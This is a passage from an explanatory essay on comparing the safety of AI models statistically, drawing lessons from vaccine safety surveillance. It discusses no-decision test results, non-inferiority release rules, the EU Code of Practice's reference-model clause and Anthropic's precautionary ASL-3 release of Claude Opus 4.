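Lieu and colleagues write that the method isn't designed to show definitively whether a vaccine causes an event, so a signal needs further study. After the MMRV signal in February 2007, investigators found that the seizures clustered 7 to 10 days after vaccination. CDC, the US public health agency, describes a follow-up study that compared 43,353 children who received MMRV with 314,599 who received two separate vaccines at the same visit. Researchers checked the diagnoses against medical records and adjusted for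 age and influenza season. According to CDC's *MMRV Vaccine Safety Studies*, the rates of fever-related seizures were 8.5 per 10,000 children after MMRV and 4.2 after the separate vaccines. That ratio of about two is larger than the 1.57 in the original signal, which counted all seizures over 42 days. Defining an incident narrowly can make a real difference easier to see. *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* recounts that the US vaccine advisory committee changed its recommendation in 2008 after seeing the preliminary findings.

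Sequential tests also assume that past counts stay the same, but investigators may later find that an incident wasn't real or involved the other model. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, give an example that is easy to adapt to AI models. Suppose A has a third of the exposure and all four incidents so far involve A. If the rates are equal, the chance of this is 1.2%. If one of the four turns out to involve B instead, the relevant probability is that of A having at least three of the four, which is 11.1%.

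In Silva and Maro's simulations with a known baseline rate, three wrongly added events raised the error rate from 5% to 17%. Planning for up to three such mistakes lowered it to 4.7%, but increased the maximum length of surveillance from about 18 expected events to 25. That trade-off seems reasonable for a developer whose first incident reports often turn out to be wrong.

### Why large counts can still mislead

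Even a large and accurate count can lead to the wrong verdict if people use the two models differently. In this hypothetical example, A mostly runs as an agent and B mostly answers questions in a chat.

| Use | A: incidents / sessions | B: incidents / sessions | A: rate per 100,000 | B: rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 80 / 800,000 | 24 / 200,000 | 10 | 12 |
| Chat | 2 / 200,000 | 12 / 800,000 | 1 | 1.5 |
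| Total | 82 / 1,000,000 | 36 / 1,000,000 | 8.2 | 3.6 |

B has the higher incident rate in both kinds of use, although the totals make A look more than twice as dangerous and the exact test gives a one-sided probability below 1 in 10,000. Calculating A's expected incidents separately for each kind of use and adding them gives 86, close to the actual 82, so the correct result is no decision.

Detection can distort the comparison in a similar way. If the developer of A discovers a share d_A of its incidents and the developer of B a share d_B, then with equal exposure the ratio of the expected counts is

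$$\frac{\lambda_A\,d_A}{\lambda_B\,d_B}.$$

The exact test can't separate a difference in true incident rates from a difference in the share of incidents each developer finds. With 900 incidents recorded for model A and 300 for the other model, the test would clearly show that the counts differ, but the true rates could still be equal if A's developer finds three times as large a share.

Differences of this size occur in practice. *SMS-Based Active Surveillance of Adverse Events following Immunization in Children* reports 32.3 fever-related seizures per 100,000 doses of MMRV, while a systematic review found about 96. Two studies of children of similar ages, with similar follow-up periods, found 58 and 70. The paper attributes the gap mainly to its reliance on families to report events, since parents may not report a seizure that passes without lasting harm. Users probably also leave some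 minor AI incidents unreported.

Better monitoring can reverse a ranking. When the Vaccine Safety Datalink's researchers first tried sequential tests on old data, an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although earlier trials had suggested the opposite. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* explains that recorded seizure rates had risen over time, most likely because data collection had improved. A developer who introduces better monitoring along with a new model could similarly make that model look worse.

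Late discovery has the opposite effect, because a new model's incidents have had less time to be discovered. Suppose developers discover 40% of incidents within a month and 90% within a year, and two equally safe models each had 100 incidents, the older model a year ago and the newer model last month. Developers would know about 90 of the older model's incidents but only 40 of the newer model's, so the exact test would wrongly favour the newer model. To avoid this, the evaluator can count only incidents discovered within a fixed time of happening, such as 30 days, for both models.

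A developer comparing two versions of its own model can avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning users to one version or the other during the same period and monitoring both the same way. Rival companies can't easily do this, so a verdict based on their published incident counts deserves much less trust, however large the counts are.

### Disclosures without a denominator

A published incident count means little without the exposure. If one developer discloses 4 incidents with its agent and a rival discloses 12, readers who don't know how many hours each agent ran can't tell which model had the higher incident rate.

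Drug companies offer an example of fuller disclosure. In *Early Post-Marketing Safety Surveillance for the Respiratory Syncytial Virus Prefusion F Protein Vaccine*, Verheust, Deraedt and Bryan (2025) report on a vaccine made by their employer, GSK. They give the number of reports (1,301), the number of doses distributed (over 9.1 million) and the date they stopped counting. They also compare the number of cases of two serious conditions with the number expected.

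Even when the exposure is known, readers need to know how the company looked for problems. GSK's figures come to about 1.4 reports per 10,000 doses. *Adverse Events Following Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Vaccination and the Case of Seizures*, which used diaries kept by families, found 46 reports per 100 doses of MMRV, most of them of fever. The vaccines and age groups differ, but these figures don't show that one vaccine is 3,000 times safer than the other.

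AI developers' published safety tests often lack a usable denominator too. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None gave the information needed to account for related trials.

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows why the unit of exposure also matters. It reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, but testers sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that the rate per response, which matters more to users, can't be calculated from these figures. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five such responses, that rate could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. This fivefold range is wider than most differences a buyer would want to detect between two models.

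## What should follow a no-decision result?

When a comparison ends with no decision, the developer still has to release the new model or hold it back. Holding it back keeps the current model in service, with whatever failures it has. A release rule therefore needs a default action for comparisons that end with no decision.

### Five possible defaults

The most obvious default is to keep the current model. This makes sense if there is good evidence that it is safe enough, but the fact that it was released first isn't evidence of that.

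A developer can also release the new model but treat it as the riskier of the two, with stronger filters and closer monitoring than the test results alone would justify. If the new model later turns out to be no worse, the developer has used some unnecessary safeguards and can remove them.

A restricted release limits who can use the new model or what it can do. The developer might offer it only to vetted customers or switch off the tools that attackers exploit most. The release also produces incident data. Incidents in a small trial can show that the model is unsafe, but their absence is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

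A developer who collects more data after a no-decision result needs a stated limit. Otherwise, it can delay forever or keep testing until its preferred answer appears. A recent delay at Anthropic had a date but no published test result that would end it. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company may extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January. Anthropic wanted the time to build protections, not to settle a comparison, but a developer waiting for more test data needs a clearer stopping point.

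Finally, the developer can rely on other evidence, such as earlier comparisons or incident records. The plan should name this evidence before the test, because people who look for it after an undecided result will probably find something that supports the release they wanted.

### The same result under different costs

Suppose model B from the red-team example is in service and A is its proposed replacement. A's measured attack success rate was 2.6 points higher, but the comparison ended with no decision. The service faces 50,000 attacks a month and each successful one does $100 of harm. A would bring $100,000 a month in other benefits, and the next version will replace it in six months.

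Releasing A is worthwhile if these benefits exceed the extra harm. If V is the monthly benefit, h the harm per successful attack and N the number of attacks, the break-even difference is

$$\delta^{*} = \frac{V}{hN} = \frac{100{,}000}{100 \times 50{,}000} = 2 \text{ points}.$$

With a prior that treats all differences as equally likely, the expected difference is the measured 2.6 points. That means 1,300 more successful attacks a month, or $780,000 of extra harm over six months. Keeping B gives up $600,000 in benefits.

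The developer could also keep B for one more month, spend $40,000 on 2,000 new prompts, and then choose the cheaper option. The combined results have a 32% chance of bringing the expected difference below 2 points, in which case the developer would use A for the remaining five months. The expected cost of this plan is about $576,000.

The table changes one assumption at a time. Costs are in thousands of dollars.

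| Case | Keep B | Release A | Test for a month first | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 600 | 780 | 576 | Test |
| A successful attack does $400 of harm | 600 | 3,120 | 616 | Keep B |
| A successful attack does $50 of harm | 600 | 390 | 455 | Release A |
| The next version is due in two months | 200 | 260 | 227 | Keep B |
| Past differences centre on zero, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points | 600 | 390 | 444 | Release A |

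The red team's data are the same in every row. In the last row, the past comparisons halve the expected difference to 1.3 points, which reverses the choice between A and B.

A restricted release can be cheaper than any of these. If vetted customers account for 60% of A's benefits but only 20% of the attacks, releasing A to them alone costs $396,000 in the first case ($240,000 in lost benefits and $156,000 in harm). The restricted release is the cheapest option in every row except the one with $400 of harm per attack, where it costs $864,000.

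Rice and Krakauer's cost-based threshold uses the same cost for every undecided comparison, but here that cost depends on what the developer does next. The calculation also includes only the average harm. Nobody has a credible dollar figure for the harm of helping someone build a biological weapon, so for harms like that a developer should probably set a limit on the risk first, then compare the costs of only the options within that limit.

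### Who has to prove what?

One rule lets a developer release a new model unless the test shows that it is worse. Another allows release only if the test shows that the model is non-inferior. On the red-team data, A passes the first rule but fails the second at a margin of 2 points.

The table shows how often a new model would pass each rule, assuming the same variability as in the red-team example. The first rule uses a two-sided 5% test, and the second uses a one-sided 5% test with a 2-point margin.

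| Shared prompts | 4 points worse, passes "not shown worse" | 4 points worse, passes "non-inferior" | Equally safe, passes "non-inferior" | 1 point safer, passes "non-inferior" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 1% | 16% | 25% |
| 500 | 18% | 0.1% | 42% | 69% |
| 2,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 89% | over 99% |

Under the first rule, a developer with a more dangerous model gains by running a small test. With 100 prompts, the model passes three times in four, and the developer can truthfully say that the difference was not significant. An equally safe model passes 97.5% of the time whatever the size of the test, so even an honest developer has no reason to run a larger one. Under the second rule, the developer needs a precise test to get the model approved.

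The non-inferiority rule also has a weakness, because a test that can't detect failures makes any two models look alike. Suppose the judge in the 2,000-prompt test misses three-quarters of harmful answers from both models. A true difference of 4 points then measures as 1 point, and the more dangerous model passes about 70% of the time instead of almost never. Prompts that are too easy have a similar effect. A regulator can guard against this by requiring the developer to run the same test on an older model with a known weakness. If the test doesn't detect that weakness, it provides little evidence that the new model is non-inferior.

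### Do strict rules block real improvements?

A strict rule can keep a more dangerous model in service. With 500 prompts, a replacement that is truly 1 point safer fails the non-inferiority test 31% of the time. If the rule required proof that the replacement is better, the same replacement would fail about 89% of the time. At 50,000 attacks a month, each month of delay would let through 500 attacks that the safer model would have stopped.

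The simplest response is for the developer to run a bigger test. With 2,000 prompts, the non-inferiority rule blocks fewer than 1% of such replacements. This helps less when the developer is small or each trial needs an expert. In those cases, a restricted release seems a better default than a ban. A rule also needs an exception for emergencies. If attackers have found a serious flaw in the current model, its known failures are strong evidence for replacing it, even with a less tested version.

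A harder objection comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet. The argument could justify releasing a model after an undecided test, but it depends on what rivals would do and how bad their models are. Comparing the developer's own two models provides no evidence about either. Any developer could make the same argument, so one that relies on it should have to produce evidence about its rivals. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomes the candour about what one company can do alone, but worries that others will use the policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

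### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains a rule of this kind. Developers can follow the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) reduces the obligations for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, describes the clause as broad and as one reason the Code focuses on the most advanced models.

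The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office.
- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

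An older model can therefore serve as the reference without ever having passed the full assessment.

The developer then compares the two models separately for each systemic risk, such as help with cyberattacks. The new model must not create any materially different way for the harm to happen. It must score no higher than the reference model on every relevant lightweight benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer must also know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

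Lower scores count as safer because the benchmarks are mainly meant to measure dangerous capabilities. The condition would have to be reversed for a test of refusals, where a high score is good.

The Code doesn't specify how large a "negligible margin of error" is or how confident the developer must be. Suppose the new model is exactly as capable as the reference and the developer runs five independent benchmarks.

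| Reading of the benchmark condition | Chance that the equal model passes all five |
|---|---|
| No measured score is higher | 3% |
| No score is significantly higher | 88% |
| Every score is non-inferior, with a 2-point margin and 2,000 questions per benchmark | 56% |

Under the middle reading, small tests make it easier for a more capable model to pass. With only 100 questions per benchmark, a model that is truly 4 points more capable on all five would still pass about 24% of the time. The last reading fits the text best, since the Code tells developers to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". If that reading is right, an undecided benchmark comparison shouldn't qualify a model for the reduced obligations. But the developer chooses the benchmarks and the margin, and makes the first judgement.

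A model that fails to qualify isn't banned. Its developer loses several exemptions and has to:

- arrange independent external evaluations, or show that a proper search found no qualified evaluator
- give outside evaluators free access to the model after release
- update the report to the AI Office at least every six months, if the model is among the developer's most capable and has changed
- publish summaries of the safety framework and the model report where this is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

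The default after an undecided comparison is a full risk assessment. The developer can still release the model if the assessment finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, the developer has to add safeguards and assess the model again before releasing it, and may have to restrict or withdraw it. This default seems sensible because, if the comparison fails to recognize that a safe model is equivalent, the developer has extra work to do but can still release it.

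The rules are weakest when a reference model loses its status. The developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it had skipped. During that time, it still has a separate duty to act on unacceptable risks, but the outside evaluations that might reveal them could be months away.

The provision's wording appears not to have changed, but enforcement has. The European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, mentions no revision and lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI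 Office's first requests for information*. It could use such requests to ask developers which margin they applied.

### Claude Opus 4 and a threshold nobody could rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. A model crosses that threshold if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic was testing one model against a fixed level rather than comparing two models, but it also needed a default for an undecided result.

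The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed Anthropic to release a model under its ordinary safeguards, called ASL-2, only if it could show that the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Otherwise the model needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. This clear difference between the two models did not settle whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic released Opus 4 with them as a precaution and continued to evaluate whether they were necessary. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

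The safeguards included classifiers that block a narrow range of harmful content, rewards for people who find ways around them, and tighter protection against theft of the model. Vetted users could get exemptions from some of the blocking. Anthropic accepted that the safeguards would add computing costs and wrongly block some requests. It also reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model didn't need them.

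A default that relies on safeguards works only if they are ready in time. Anthropic could follow such a default because it had planned ahead. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it hadn't yet established that they were necessary. Without that preparation, its policy would have required it to either delay the release or improvise temporary protections.

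Anthropic presented its ASL-3 protections as a reversible precaution, but its 2026 policy promises to maintain or improve them for models with this capability. In a February post introducing the first version of that policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which quick tests can't show whether the biological risk is low or high. Longer studies, including a large laboratory trial, also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Collecting more data is therefore a poor default response to a no-decision result when the next model will arrive before the data.

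Anthropic also admits that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to act. A precautionary default can protect one developer's users even if it doesn't persuade anyone else. The newer policy replaces most of the fixed safety levels with a recommendation that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. Under this recommendation, developers would still have to show that their models are safe, but Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It also concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment.

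### What to fix in advance

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers choose when to stop testing and what counts as a conclusive result, but don't have to disclose that they made these choices. A written plan would make the choices visible. The table gives an example for replacing one model with another.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of shared attack prompts that produce a harmful answer, with the judge's errors checked separately for each model |
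| Margin | The new model must be less than 2 points worse |
| Error rates | 5% risk of accepting a model that is 2 points worse, and about an 85% chance of accepting an equally safe one |
| Cap | 2,000 prompts, with one earlier look after 1,000 and a one-sided threshold of 3% at each look |
| Default action | Keep the current model, and offer the new one only to vetted customers with extra monitoring |
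| Who may extend the test | A risk officer with no product duties, once, on fresh prompts |

Repeated tests weaken the error guarantee. A model that is exactly 2 points worse has a 5% chance of passing one test, but about a 10% chance of passing at least one of two and a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. If the plan allows a second test, it should state the combined error rate or set a stricter threshold for both tests.

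The person who approves an extension shouldn't be the one who wants the release. Similarly, in the arrangement the EU Code presumes adequate, an executive who oversees risk monitoring can't also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies this division of responsibilities as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification and provides a checklist for it.

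Developers sometimes have good reasons to change a plan, but a change made just before a decision is hard to trust. Anthropic revised its safety policy on 14 May 2025, the same month it released Opus 4. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, objected that the revised policy didn't define the next safety level, ASL-4, although Anthropic had promised in 2023 to do so before reaching ASL-3. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that an October 2024 revision had already superseded the 2023 policy. Readers could check both claims only because Anthropic had published dated copies of its earlier versions. A developer comparing models can likewise publish dated versions of its test plans and apply any change only to comparisons that haven't started.
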